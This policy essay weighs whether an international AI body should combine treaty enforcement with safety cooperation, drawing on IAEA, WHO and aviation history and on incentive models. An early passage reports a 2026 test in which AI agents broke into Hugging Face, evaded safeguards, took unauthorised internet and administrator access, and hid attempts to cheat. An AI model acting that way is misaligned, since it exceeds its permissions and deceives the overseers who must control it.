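# One International AI Agency or Separate Bodies for Security and Safety?

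## What are the two missions, and what would it mean to combine them?

International agencies already deal with nuclear energy, public health and civil aviation, and researchers and officials have proposed similar bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). Such a body could catch states and developers that break agreed limits on dangerous AI, and it could also help all states and developers make their systems safer. Other fields have long faced the question of whether one organisation should do both jobs. The question is hard because the two jobs require different things from the same governments and companies.

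A test in the summer of 2026 illustrates the difficulty. During the test, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to a UN News story in Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Agents got past the test's safeguards, gained internet and administrator access without permission, and concealed their attempts to cheat.

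That break-in became public. Suppose the next one happens in a country that has signed a treaty limiting dangerous AI, and only the developer and its government know. The government has good reason to tell an international body. Developers elsewhere may well use similar training methods, and a frank account of which safeguard failed and how long it took anyone to notice might prevent a repeat. The body might also send people who can help. But if the body can also accuse states of breaking the treaty, it could use the same account as evidence against the government. The account might show that the model was more capable than the treaty allows, or that the government's regulator had been careless. The government can file a full report, file an incomplete one or keep quiet, and its choice will depend partly on who else can read what it files.

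### The two missions

The security mission is to detect, report and respond to breaches of agreed limits on dangerous AI, including its spread to anyone the agreement bars from having it. In practice that would probably mean inspecting data centres, tracking advanced chips, auditing the training of large models and publishing findings. An agency with this mission treats governments and developers as possible violators. It needs the right to enter their sites, see their records and return if their answers are inconsistent, even when they are reluctant to grant it. A state that is cheating will not report itself, so an agency that relied on goodwill would learn mostly about states with nothing to hide.

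The safety mission is technical cooperation to prevent accidents and loss of control, through shared research, incident reports, standards and assistance. Loss of control means that people can no longer dependably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In this mission, the agency works with engineers, evaluators and regulators as colleagues and needs them to share information candidly and willingly. Legal powers are a poor substitute, because an inspector can demand a log file but can hardly compel an engineer to mention a near miss that the log didn't record, or to say which of the team's safeguards she distrusts.

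Much of the work that international bodies might do on AI belongs clearly to one mission or the other. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides this work into eight functions. Safety research belongs to the safety mission. Monitoring compliance belongs to the security mission, as does most control of inputs such as chips, data and models. Standards are harder to place, because writing them and helping countries apply them is cooperative work, yet the paper groups both tasks with monitoring, under rulemaking and enforcement. That grouping makes sense because once a standard is binding, somebody has to check whether states follow it, and the check can end in an accusation.

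A single incident can also concern both missions. For the safety mission, the Hugging Face break-in was an accident, since nobody at OpenAI set out to attack another company. Under a treaty that forbade running such agents without adequate containment, it would also have been a violation. In its brief on the case, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggested that countries may increasingly have to treat AI safety as part of their shared security, and not just as something for companies to manage. If so, more and more events will concern both missions.

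The word "security" can also confuse readers, because its meaning varies by field. In aviation it usually means protection against hijackers and bombs. *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (Hibbs 2017) traces its use at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to a concern in the 1970s with keeping nuclear material under physical control. AI companies often use it to mean protecting their models from theft. The security mission here is different from all three, because it involves policing states' promises. Its closest nuclear counterpart is the IAEA's safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the agency verifies that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

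### Promotion is a third job

Promotion means spreading a technology and its benefits. It is easy to confuse with the safety mission, since both involve training courses, equipment and visiting experts, and governments tend to welcome both. But promoters aim to get more countries to use the technology, while a safety adviser may succeed by persuading a country to wait.

Promoting nuclear energy and keeping it safe can coexist, and sometimes the same programme serves both. In 2006, Hibbs attended a four-day IAEA seminar for countries newly interested in nuclear power. Before it began, the head of an East African delegation told Hibbs that his country planned to have its first plant in ten years; afterwards, he said it would need thirty. Hibbs offered the story as a reply to critics who see a basic conflict between promotion and safety. It shows that an agency can promote a technology without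 simply pushing it, but it is one anecdote, and we can learn little from it about what happens when a project is already under way and a supplier is waiting to be paid.

The difference is at least as sharp for AI. In Ho and colleagues' scheme, safety research does nothing to spread beneficial technology, while giving countries access to AI does so directly but only "maybe" helps to ensure safe development and use. Wider access could even work against the security mission, because a capable general-purpose model can help someone design a weapon as well as help a hospital. An international body that gives countries computing power and models is therefore not necessarily doing safety work, even though it is helping them.

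Promotion still matters to the choice between one agency and two, because it can give states a reason to join. According to Hibbs, most IAEA members belong mainly for the technical cooperation programme, which gives them equipment, training and expert help. States that join for these benefits are then in the same organisation as the inspectors.

### Three older agencies

Three agencies offer most of the relevant experience, and they differ a good deal in what they can make a state do.

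The IAEA began work in 1957 and had 168 member states by 2017, with a 35-member Board of Governors and a General Conference of all members. Its three jobs are to apply safeguards, to promote nuclear safety through standards and review teams, and to run technical cooperation. This combination dates from the bargain its members struck when they founded it. The agency has stronger powers over safeguards than over safety. Safeguards agreements bind the states that sign them, and the Board can report a violator to the UN Security Council. The safety standards do not bind members in the same way. As Hibbs noted, the agency tried to make them compulsory as early as the 1960s, but the Board never agreed.

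The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, is the UN's health agency, and most states belong to it. It coordinates the response to outbreaks, issues health guidance and helps national health ministries. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement, require states to notify the WHO of events that may become international health emergencies. But the WHO has no right to send investigators into a country that refuses them, or to fine a government for failing to report.

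The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which began work as a permanent body in 1947. Nearly every state is a member. ICAO sets standards for air navigation, accident investigation and protecting aircraft from attack, and it audits how well governments oversee their own aviation industries. It cannot ground an airline or close an airport, and a state that does not follow one of its standards can generally file notice of the difference.

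### Five degrees of separation

Two missions can sit closer together or further apart. Five arrangements cover most of the range, from the tightest to the loosest:

1. One staff for both missions. British workplace-safety inspectors advise employers about hazards and can also take enforcement action against them.
2. Separate departments under one head. The IAEA has different departments for safeguards, nuclear safety and technical cooperation, all of them under one Director General.
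3. One treaty with two organs. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a facilitative branch to help countries comply and an enforcement branch to rule on those that did not.
4. Separate bodies linked by agreement. The WHO has an arrangement to give the UN technical support when the Secretary-General investigates an alleged biological attack.
5. Unconnected bodies. The Australia Group, an informal club of states that coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons, works apart from the WHO.

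A combined agency is one organisation, with one head and one governing board, that has both the security and the safety mission. It can use a shared staff or separate departments. Separate bodies have their own heads, boards and staff, whether or not an agreement links them. A treaty with two organs can create either arrangement. If each organ hires its own staff and answers to its own board, the treaty has in effect created two bodies. If the organs share a secretariat, as the Kyoto Protocol's two branches did, they are less separate than the treaty's wording suggests.

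The options along the scale differ in how easily information, people and money move between the missions. With a single staff, the same official may hear an admission and, days later, draft the accusation that follows from it. Unconnected bodies avoid that problem, but the inspectors may never hear of an accident that would have helped them decide where to look, and a laboratory may have to give the same records to both organisations. The arrangements in the middle are meant to gain some of the benefits of sharing without losing too much trust.

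### Which AI bodies exist at the end of 2026

No global body has the security mission for AI. The closest equivalent is export controls on advanced chips, which individual governments run and which Ho and colleagues listed in 2023 as an existing effort to control AI's inputs. Existing international bodies work on safety or promotion, or discuss both.

A single UN General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up two AI bodies. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. It assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one annual report, plus shorter thematic briefs such as the one on the Hugging Face break-in. The reports must be "policy-relevant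 but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can present evidence to governments but may not recommend what to do about it. This work is useful to the part of the safety mission concerned with shared knowledge. The resolution gives the Panel no power to demand records from a developer or to rule that a state has broken a promise.

The other UN body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss cooperation. Its agenda covers both safety and promotion, with topics ranging from safe and trustworthy AI to human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries' access to computing power. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) reported in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Secretary-General António Guterres announced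 a Global Fund for AI and a network for building AI capacity there, both closer to promotion than to accident prevention. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly confined the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, which excludes some of the systems most relevant to a security mission.

The network of national AI institutes comes nearest to the safety mission in its everyday work. Governments launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes so that their technical staff could compare ways of testing advanced models. It has no treaty behind it and cannot oblige a company or a member government to hand anything over. In 2025, two of its leading members dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither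 change gave an institute the international security mission, since there is no agreement for it to enforce, but the British name makes it harder for foreign partners to tell which kind of organisation they are dealing with.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most ambitious newcomer and the only one of these bodies with a founding treaty. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa as members, but not the United States, Britain or any EU country. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to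 EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

The organisation is still being set up. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, as the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) noted in an analysis of the text. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), making China the first country to do so, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

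WAICO's main job is to promote AI. Its priorities, in SESEC's summary, begin with building AI capacity in developing countries, then matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it. The treaty also mentions safety. One of the four purposes Magliveras lists is to address AI's risks together, and members are to coordinate technical standards and governance rules. But the listed functions include no inspections and no procedure against violators, and they cover only civilian AI. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), observed that WAICO presents safety and governance largely as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. That conflates spreading AI with governing its risks, which are worth keeping separate, though Blablová also thought the organisation could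 do real good if it led to more rigorous testing of Chinese and other models.

Its structure would let it take on more. A Council of member states makes decisions, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council may also set up subsidiary bodies, a power members could use to create a proper safety programme. If members ever agreed on limits and wanted someone to check compliance, an inspectorate might end up under the same Council as the people handing out the technology.

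## How could suspicion from one mission damage the other?

If WAICO acquired inspectors, a government that had happily hosted its trainers might start to wonder what the trainers were writing down. This would be spillover of suspicion, in which people cooperate less with the safety mission because they fear the security mission. It could happen even if the trainers were writing down nothing of interest, because governments act on what they believe about an agency, and such a belief is hard to disprove.

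### Four routes for suspicion

A treaty member that reports a break-in like the one at Hugging Face risks having the agency use its safety report as evidence of a breach of the treaty. After one accusation based on a candid report, lawyers in every other member government would want to review the next report before it went out. Their editing could do more damage than outright refusals to report, since an edited report would still arrive on time and in the right format, but without the paragraph that engineers elsewhere needed.

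Governments may also fear that visiting experts gather intelligence. An adviser who comes to improve a data centre's safeguards needs to see much of what a spy would want to see, including the weak points. Researchers have studied a similar case in public health. In July 2011 the Pakistani public learned that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news in a propaganda campaign against vaccines. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimated the effect by comparing changes in vaccination between cohorts of children and between districts. The working paper put the fall in vaccination rates at 12 to 20% for each standard deviation of support for Islamist parties, while the published version gives declines of 23 to 39%. *Collateral damage from violent incidents* reports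 that attacks on polio immunisation workers in Pakistan, and deaths and injuries among them, increased substantially after the operation.

These figures combine the effects of the ruse and the Taliban's propaganda, and they concern parents, who have fewer ways than a ministry to check a visitor's credentials. A bigger problem for anyone who favours separate bodies is that the CIA and the health services were already separate organisations. The vaccinators lost trust because the CIA had shown that work like theirs could serve as cover.

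An accusation can also provoke retaliation against the whole agency. The accused government will probably target the part that is easiest to hurt, which is likely to be the safety programme, even if nobody believes the safety staff did anything wrong. The government may have a treaty obligation to keep admitting inspectors, but it can stop lending engineers, hosting workshops and reporting near misses without breaking any promise. It might also withhold its dues, and its allies might join in.

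If the agency also polices a treaty, even governments that have no quarrel with it may doubt that its technical findings are impartial. Suppose it advises a country against deploying a model because the containment is inadequate. Officials there may ask whether its engineers reached that view on their own or whether its inspectors wanted the project stopped and looked for a technical reason. Countries that already see limits on AI as a way for the leading powers to stay ahead will readily have such doubts.

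### Softened enforcement

Safety work can also damage security work through softened enforcement, in which an agency goes easy on violations to keep its cooperative work going. For example, the head of a combined agency might learn that a country has trained a model larger than the treaty allows. If the same country hosts the agency's regional testing centre and files some of its most useful incident reports, an accusation would put both at risk. The head might ask instead for another round of talks, or for a finding of "discrepancies", and could sincerely believe that this serves safety best.

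A combined AI agency could issue mild findings to avoid losing a testing centre, even if nobody involved were corrupt. Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) argued that US government agencies systematically neglect goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with goals that are easier to measure. This can happen even if no industry has captured the agency and its staff want what the legislature wants. Biber's examples include the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to encourage air transport as well as keep it safe. In a combined AI agency, every member state would notice the loss of a testing centre, but the harm from a mild finding would be harder to see because it would be spread over years and over countries that might otherwise have been deterred from cheating.

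Softened enforcement is also hard to observe from outside. An agency that overlooks violations and one that finds none can publish identical annual reports.

### When does it pay to report?

Consider a government or developer that has just had an incident and must decide whether to report it. Let B be the help it gains by reporting, p the chance that the report leads to a penalty, and C the size of that penalty. Let q be the chance that someone discovers its silence, and D the punishment for that. On average, reporting is worth B − pC and silence is worth −qD, so the party reports if

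B + qD > pC.

The numbers in the following table are invented. In all three cases the help is worth 10 and the penalty is 100.

| Situation | p | q | D | B + qD | pC | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports seldom lead to penalties; silence is safe | 0.05 | 0 | any | 10 | 5 | Reports |
| Reports often lead to penalties; silence is safe | 0.3 | 0 | any | 10 | 30 | Stays silent |
| Reports often lead to penalties; silence is risky | 0.3 | 0.25 | 150 | 47.5 | 30 | Reports |

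If silence carries no risk of punishment, the party reports only if p is below 0.1. If p is 0.3 and the punishment for silence is 150, reporting is the better choice only if q is above about 0.13.

Combining the missions is likely to raise p, because the people who receive reports work alongside the people who draft accusations. Firewalls try to keep p low, and so does the US aviation reporting scheme, in which pilots send their accounts to NASA instead of the regulator. But a combined agency may also raise q, if its safety staff notice things that inspectors would miss. So a combined agency deters reporting when detection is weak and may encourage it when detection is strong. For AI, the effect would depend largely on the type of incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company, that company had its own reasons to investigate, but a model that misbehaves entirely inside its developer's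 servers may leave no trace an outsider could find.

Suspicion can also lower B, because help is worth less to a government that thinks the helper is spying or slanting the advice. The party has to guess at all of these quantities, so a rumour that the agency shares its files may deter reports as effectively as an actual policy of sharing them.

Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, modelled a more elaborate version of this choice, in which a government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. Reporting may bring medical help, but it is also likely to bring trade sanctions. They found that sanctions can encourage disclosure if other countries impose them out of fear of an undetected outbreak, because a country that stays silent then suffers too. The simple rule represents this effect with qD. They also found that better detection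 technology may fail to promote disclosure, because the country loses more trade by reporting truthfully. The effect of better technology therefore depends on who has it. If outsiders can detect a hidden incident, q rises, but a more accurate test used by the government itself can make its report more damaging.

Meningitis reports from Africa come fairly close to testing the rule on states. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and its officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was endemic. A country that reported cases might therefore make travel harder for its own pilgrims. From 1996, an international group offered subsidised vaccine to countries whose reports showed an epidemic. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (2014), Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani followed 54 African countries through both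 changes. After the Saudi requirement, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting cases each year, relative to the earlier trend. After the vaccine offer, the trend reversed, and 6.2% more countries reported cases each year.

The fall was much smaller in the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a history of epidemics, which could not credibly claim to have no cases. The rule predicts this if silence is riskier for them. The evidence for the fall is weaker than for the rise. When the researchers used measles reports as a comparison, the fall shrank to 3.4% a year and was only marginally significant, while the rise held up at 6.6%. The WHO standardised its reporting method when the vaccine scheme began, which may explain part of the rise. However, reporting rose most outside the belt, where better procedures should have mattered less. The researchers warn that their observational study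 cannot prove causality.

The penalty in this case came from Saudi Arabia, which could read what countries had reported to the WHO. The size of p depends on who can see a report and act on it, so a separate safety body that published everything it received would do little to protect the countries that reported to it. One Health Trust (2011) observed that countries faced no penalty for failing to report an outbreak, so D was zero.

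Companies sometimes report their own violations to regulators who can punish them. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces sanctions for companies that do so, and *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement measures or received immunity from prosecution. In terms of the rule, recent enforcement plausibly raises q and immunity lowers C. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators then scrutinised the self-reporting companies less, and that those companies' compliance improved. Economic theory has long favoured such arrangements. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that they save the cost of detecting people who confess and spare them the risk of an uncertain sanction.

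So an enforcer can receive honest reports, at least when it has inspectors who return and courts behind it. An international agency facing a large state may have neither. Leniency can also increase harm. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct*, showed that where deterrence is weak and misconduct is profitable, discounts for self-reporting can do this by making misconduct more profitable still. An AI agency that cut C to attract reports could therefore see more violations as well as more reports.

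The rule leaves out two things that matter for safety. It treats reporting as a yes-or-no choice, but even an agency that can discover hidden incidents will rarely learn that an engineer left her suspicions out of a report. Strong detection may therefore produce many incomplete reports. The rule also assumes that the party knows about the incident. Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) pointed out that more revealing tests can increase sanctions and so reduce a country's incentive to look for outbreaks. A developer could similarly avoid running an evaluation that might find a problem.

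### What the economics of organisations adds

Economists have also studied how having several jobs affects the people inside an organisation. In the basic case of *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991), a worker divides attention between a task whose results the employer can't measure (t₁) and one whose results it can (t₂). The burden of the work depends only on total attention, t₁ + t₂. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α for measured results. Any α above zero makes an hour on the measured task pay better than an hour on the other, so t₁ falls to zero. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay no bonus. The worker still does something useful for a flat salary because the model assumes that people willingly work up to a point.

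With two workers, the employer does best to give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest. It can then reward the first worker strongly without causing the second worker's tasks to be neglected. This seems to favor separate bodies, but it relies on demanding assumptions: there is one employer, the workers are identical, attention moves freely between tasks, and the employer can group the tasks however it likes.

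The point about attention fits an AI agency reasonably well, since its head has limited time and money. The assumption of a single employer does not fit, because the states on the agency's board may disagree about what they want. Dividing the agency by mission would also leave much of the distortion inside each half, because each mission has measurable and unmeasurable parts. Member states can count inspections and workshops, but not the violations that inspections deterred or the accidents that advice prevented. Holmstrom and Milgrom's conclusion also weakens if work on one task makes the other easier, because rewarding one then encourages both. Only evidence can show whether safety work and inspection help or hinder each other.

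Biber was similarly ambivalent about splitting agencies, which can remove a conflict between goals but is often impractical when the goals are closely connected. An alternative is to let a second agency comment on the first one's decisions, or even block them. Biber treated Congress as the only body that US agencies answer to, and admitted that this was a simplification. It would be a much greater simplification for an international body.

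Bonuses don't explain well what drives most public officials. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998) instead models officials who work to build a reputation. It finds that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives, especially when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is pursuing. Agencies with several missions therefore receive less autonomy. Reputation probably does matter to international officials, but the model needs an audience that rewards good performance. The head of an AI agency might need votes for a second term from states that deserve an accusation, and would then be tempted not to accuse them even if the agency had only the security mission.

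*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) bears most directly on softened enforcement. Laffont and Martimort considered regulators who look after their own interests and may strike private deals with the firm they regulate. They found that dividing regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring among several regulators reduces each one's discretion, and that competition between them makes collusion easier to prevent. The result holds under various assumptions about preferences and timing, provided that the regulators make "safe" side offers, which the firm accepts whatever its private characteristics.

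The logic partly applies to states. If the head of a safety programme has no say over findings, a state can't win a mild finding by being generous to the programme. But unlike most regulated parties, states appoint their regulator's board, fund its budget and can leave, and a powerful state might pressure two agencies as easily as one. Dividing the missions would therefore protect enforcement from bargains between departments much more than from bargains between governments.

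### How one mission could help the other

Some mechanisms favour a combined agency. The simplest is that states give inspectors access in return for assistance, as may be true of the many IAEA members that belong mainly for the technical cooperation. In a related case, countries in the meningitis vaccine scheme reported more once reporting brought them something they wanted. This raises B, but only for parties that need the help. An inspectorate would most want to visit the states with the most capable AI developers, and those states may need the help least.

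Experts who work on both missions may also notice more. An engineer who has helped a country repair its containment knows how its logs normally look, and is more likely to notice when an inspector receives a doctored set. This overlap helps the agency by raising q, but it also gives the host a good reason to keep the engineer away from the logs, and it adds to the fear that visiting experts gather intelligence.

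An agency that provides help as well as inspections is also harder to expel. A government that expels an agency that only inspects loses nothing it wants to keep. If expulsion also ends training, testing support and warnings about accidents in other countries, the government's own regulators and companies may object. But an accused government can also retaliate by threatening to end the safety programme, while the agency can hint that expulsion would end it. Who gives way depends on who needs the programme more, so an agency that needs it more than its members do is likely to soften its enforcement.

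### What each mechanism predicts

Most of these mechanisms can operate at once, and some pull in opposite directions, so theory alone will not say which dominates. They do leave different traces:

| Mechanism | What the historical record should show if it matters |
|---|---|
| Safety reports become evidence | Reports become rarer or vaguer after an agency uses one in an accusation, especially where outsiders are unlikely to discover an incident |
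| Fear that visitors gather intelligence | Hosts refuse or restrict expert visits after a spying scandal, even if they still accept written advice |
| Retaliation against the whole agency | An accused state cuts safety cooperation soon after the accusation, while uninvolved states carry on |
| Doubt about impartiality | States that nobody has accused reject technical findings, or ask another body to check them |
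| Softened enforcement | Findings come later or in milder words for states that matter to the cooperative programme than for others with similar violations |
| Assistance buys access | States that receive more help accept more inspection, and accept less when the help ends |
| Shared experts see more | Safety staff supply leads that inspectors would otherwise have missed |
| A helpful body is harder to expel | States in disputes keep their membership, and those that depend most on assistance are the least likely to leave |

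The damage must also be greater than it would have been with separate bodies to count against a combined agency. Suspicion or penalties from outside their own organisations harmed both Pakistan's vaccinators and African meningitis reporting. The most informative cases are therefore those with a sudden change, such as an accusation, a spying scandal or a new enforcement power, where researchers can compare how safety cooperation changed inside the accusing agency with how it changed elsewhere.

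## What happened when the IAEA had to promote nuclear technology and police it?

The IAEA has combined inspections with an aid programme since its early years, and it has gone through sudden changes that help distinguish the mechanisms. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while under inspection. In the 2000s the agency had to decide whether to keep helping Iran and Syria while its inspectors were investigating them. Its cooperative work was mostly promotion, so its record is better evidence of whether enforcement softens than of whether engineers will report accidents candidly.

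### The founding bargain

In 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that effective safeguards would be a precondition for access to peaceful nuclear technology. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 instead proposed an agency that would help states obtain nuclear materials and know-how, and did not mention safeguards. Negotiators saw the need for safeguards once they considered that states might divert the shared material to weapons, as Davenport explained in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (2022), a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency.

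The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, gave it both jobs. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, traced a conflict of goals to Article II, which requires the agency to try to spread the benefits of atomic energy faster and more widely, and also to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. According to Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?*, a study of how the IAEA allocates aid, the agency's functions under Article III include supplying materials, services, equipment and facilities, with due regard for the needs of poorer regions. Article XII.C allows the agency to cut assistance to a state that does not comply.

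In this design, the agency's duty to prevent military use applied to the help that it provided or supervised. David Fischer, a former Assistant Director General, recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that a wider duty was added almost by accident. At the 1956 conference on the Statute, the Americans persuaded the Thai delegation to propose a clause allowing a state to invite safeguards on its own plants. Most of those present thought this naive because they believed no sensible nation would ask for inspectors. Yet the IAEA now relies on that clause to inspect the many states without nuclear weapons that have joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Since 1970, the NPT has required these states to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. They must therefore accept inspections even if they receive no aid, but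 governments have continued to treat aid and inspections as parts of one deal. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2005) still described the treaty as a system of rewards for states that give up the option of nuclear weapons.

Many governments distrusted the inspectors from the start. Fischer recalled that some newly independent countries found the idea of unknown foreigners prowling around their most advanced laboratories almost outrageous. The first safeguards rules, agreed in 1961, covered only research reactors of up to 100 megawatts. The agency had to get a state's consent to each inspector and give at least a week's notice of a routine visit, and the host chose the inspector's route into and out of the country.

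### What the aid bought

Poorer states accepted inspections partly because technical help came with them. For its report *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1997), the US Congress's General Accounting Office asked governments how they ranked the agency's two jobs. The United States and other major donors considered safeguards the most important. Most developing countries considered technical cooperation, their main reason for belonging, just as important. One US State Department document described American support for the aid programme as the "price tag" for safeguards.

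Representatives of India, Pakistan and South Africa told the auditors that without aid the IAEA would become merely an international "policing" organisation. An American diplomat in Vienna expected several members, including India and Pakistan, to leave if the agency severely reduced its aid. All of these people had a stake in the programme. India's statement is a little odd, since GAO also noted that India had not requested any technical assistance since 1979. Its representative may have been defending a principle that mattered to developing countries generally.

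In 1996 the IAEA spent about $97 million on safeguards and $89 million on technical assistance, out of a budget of roughly $325 million. IAEA officials explained that they kept the two in balance to manage their members' competing interests. This balance may reduce conflict on the board, but it has little to do with how many inspectors or how much aid the world needs. It may also make inspection more expensive, if every increase in the safeguards budget leads to demands for more aid.

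Getmansky tested whether aid rewards concessions, using data on assistance between 2004 and 2012. Countries whose policy preferences differed from those of the United States were more likely to receive aid, and in some cases received more of it, if they had accepted tougher inspections or sat on the Board of Governors. Countries that already agreed with the United States were not rewarded this way. This fits the prediction that assistance helps the agency gain access, at least to states that would not otherwise grant it. However, the agency publishes only the aid it gives, so the study could not distinguish countries the agency had refused from countries that had never applied. The aid also averaged only about $400,000 per country per year in 2009 dollars. That might persuade a government with little to hide to accept more paperwork, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that wants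 a bomb to stop pursuing one.

### Why inspectors did not look for hidden plants

Until 1991 IAEA inspectors checked only the material and facilities that states had declared. Findlay (2021), in *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture*, described the assumptions behind this practice. Staff believed no state would deliberately build a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared one, and that inspectors could not go on a "witch hunt" for undeclared material. The agency had the power to demand special inspections, but staff assumed it could not use this power because states would object. Governments essentially nominated the inspectors, who received little training in the early years.

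Roger Howsley, who later ran the World Institute for Nuclear Security, once asked his boss at British Nuclear Fuels why safeguards covered only declared material, since nobody would divert that. His boss replied that Howsley would eventually understand what it was all about.

Most of the evidence suggests that this apparent softening of enforcement had causes other than the aid programme, even though that programme depended on members' goodwill. Rudolf Rometsch, the first head of the Safeguards Department, recalled that looking for secret activities was already "out of the question" when states negotiated the NPT inspection system in 1970. According to Fischer, the leading industrial states without nuclear weapons found the earlier rules too flexible once they realised that the rules would apply to them. The new rules set lower limits on how often inspections could take place and tried to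 confine routine visits to agreed points within each plant. Davenport added that some European states feared industrial espionage, and that states supplying uranium lobbied successfully to exempt it. These were mostly rich countries protecting their industries, and they had little need of the IAEA's aid. The fear that visitors would gather intelligence greatly damaged the inspectorate itself.

The inspectors' habits made matters worse. Findlay observed that those with an engineering background found it more satisfying to measure declared material than to speculate about what else might exist. Fischer coined the word "mufomania" for the resulting obsession with "material unaccounted for", which drew attention away from the more likely danger of an entirely secret plant. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect when one task is easier to measure than another. Measuring declared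 material and looking for secret plants were both part of the security mission, so moving the aid programme to a different agency would not have solved the problem.

Two pieces of evidence come closer to suggesting that the agency softened its enforcement. Some safeguards staff suspected that if they found a violation, member states or the agency's leaders would press them to ignore it or delay revealing it. Fischer also reported hearing in 1997 that South Africa's large stock of 90% enriched uranium had "raised eyebrows" at the agency but had apparently led to no action. South Africa had built nuclear weapons, which it later gave up. However, neither account mentions the aid programme as a motive, and an agency that only carried out inspections would have had to placate the same member states.

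### What changed after Iraq

Iraq secretly enriched uranium and carried out reprocessing experiments in buildings at its Tuwaitha site that its inspection agreements did not cover. After the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors access, the IAEA could no longer assume that a state that had agreed to safeguards was acting in good faith.

The IAEA began to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. In a 1998 speech, the agency's Director General said inspectors would take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of past nuclear work, and make more use of unannounced inspections. Under the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the Board approved in 1997, a state must report nuclear-related activities, from uranium mines to closed facilities. It must also let inspectors visit any place on a nuclear site and other places that might be involved in making nuclear fuel.

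The agency made these changes while keeping its aid programme, so having both jobs did not prevent tougher inspections once enough governments wanted them. Having both may even have helped, if Getmansky is right that the promise of aid made the Protocol more attractive. But states can decline to join the Protocol, and some have refused, arguing that the great powers are making access to nuclear technology too burdensome. Developing states made much the same objection to safeguards in the 1950s.

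The IAEA's record of detecting illicit nuclear programmes remained poor. Roberts examined those of Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea, and credited the agency's inspectors with uncovering only North Korea's, helped by American satellite images. An Iranian opposition group supplied the first evidence about Iran, and Libya announced its own programme. Roberts put much of the blame on weak legal powers and the lack of predictable penalties after detection. Both problems would remain even if the agency stopped promoting nuclear energy.

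In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had conducted undeclared enrichment experiments as recently as 2000. The IAEA's Board expressed "serious concern" but did not report the country to the UN Security Council, although it later reported Iran. South Korea helped to pay for technical cooperation, so the mild response fits the prediction that an agency will go easy on states that matter to its cooperative programme. But South Korea was also an American ally, and it had disclosed the experiments itself when it joined the Additional Protocol. Lenience towards states that come forward can be good policy, for the reasons Kaplow and Shavell gave. We cannot tell from a single case which of these considerations decided the matter.

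### Who received aid, and who checked it

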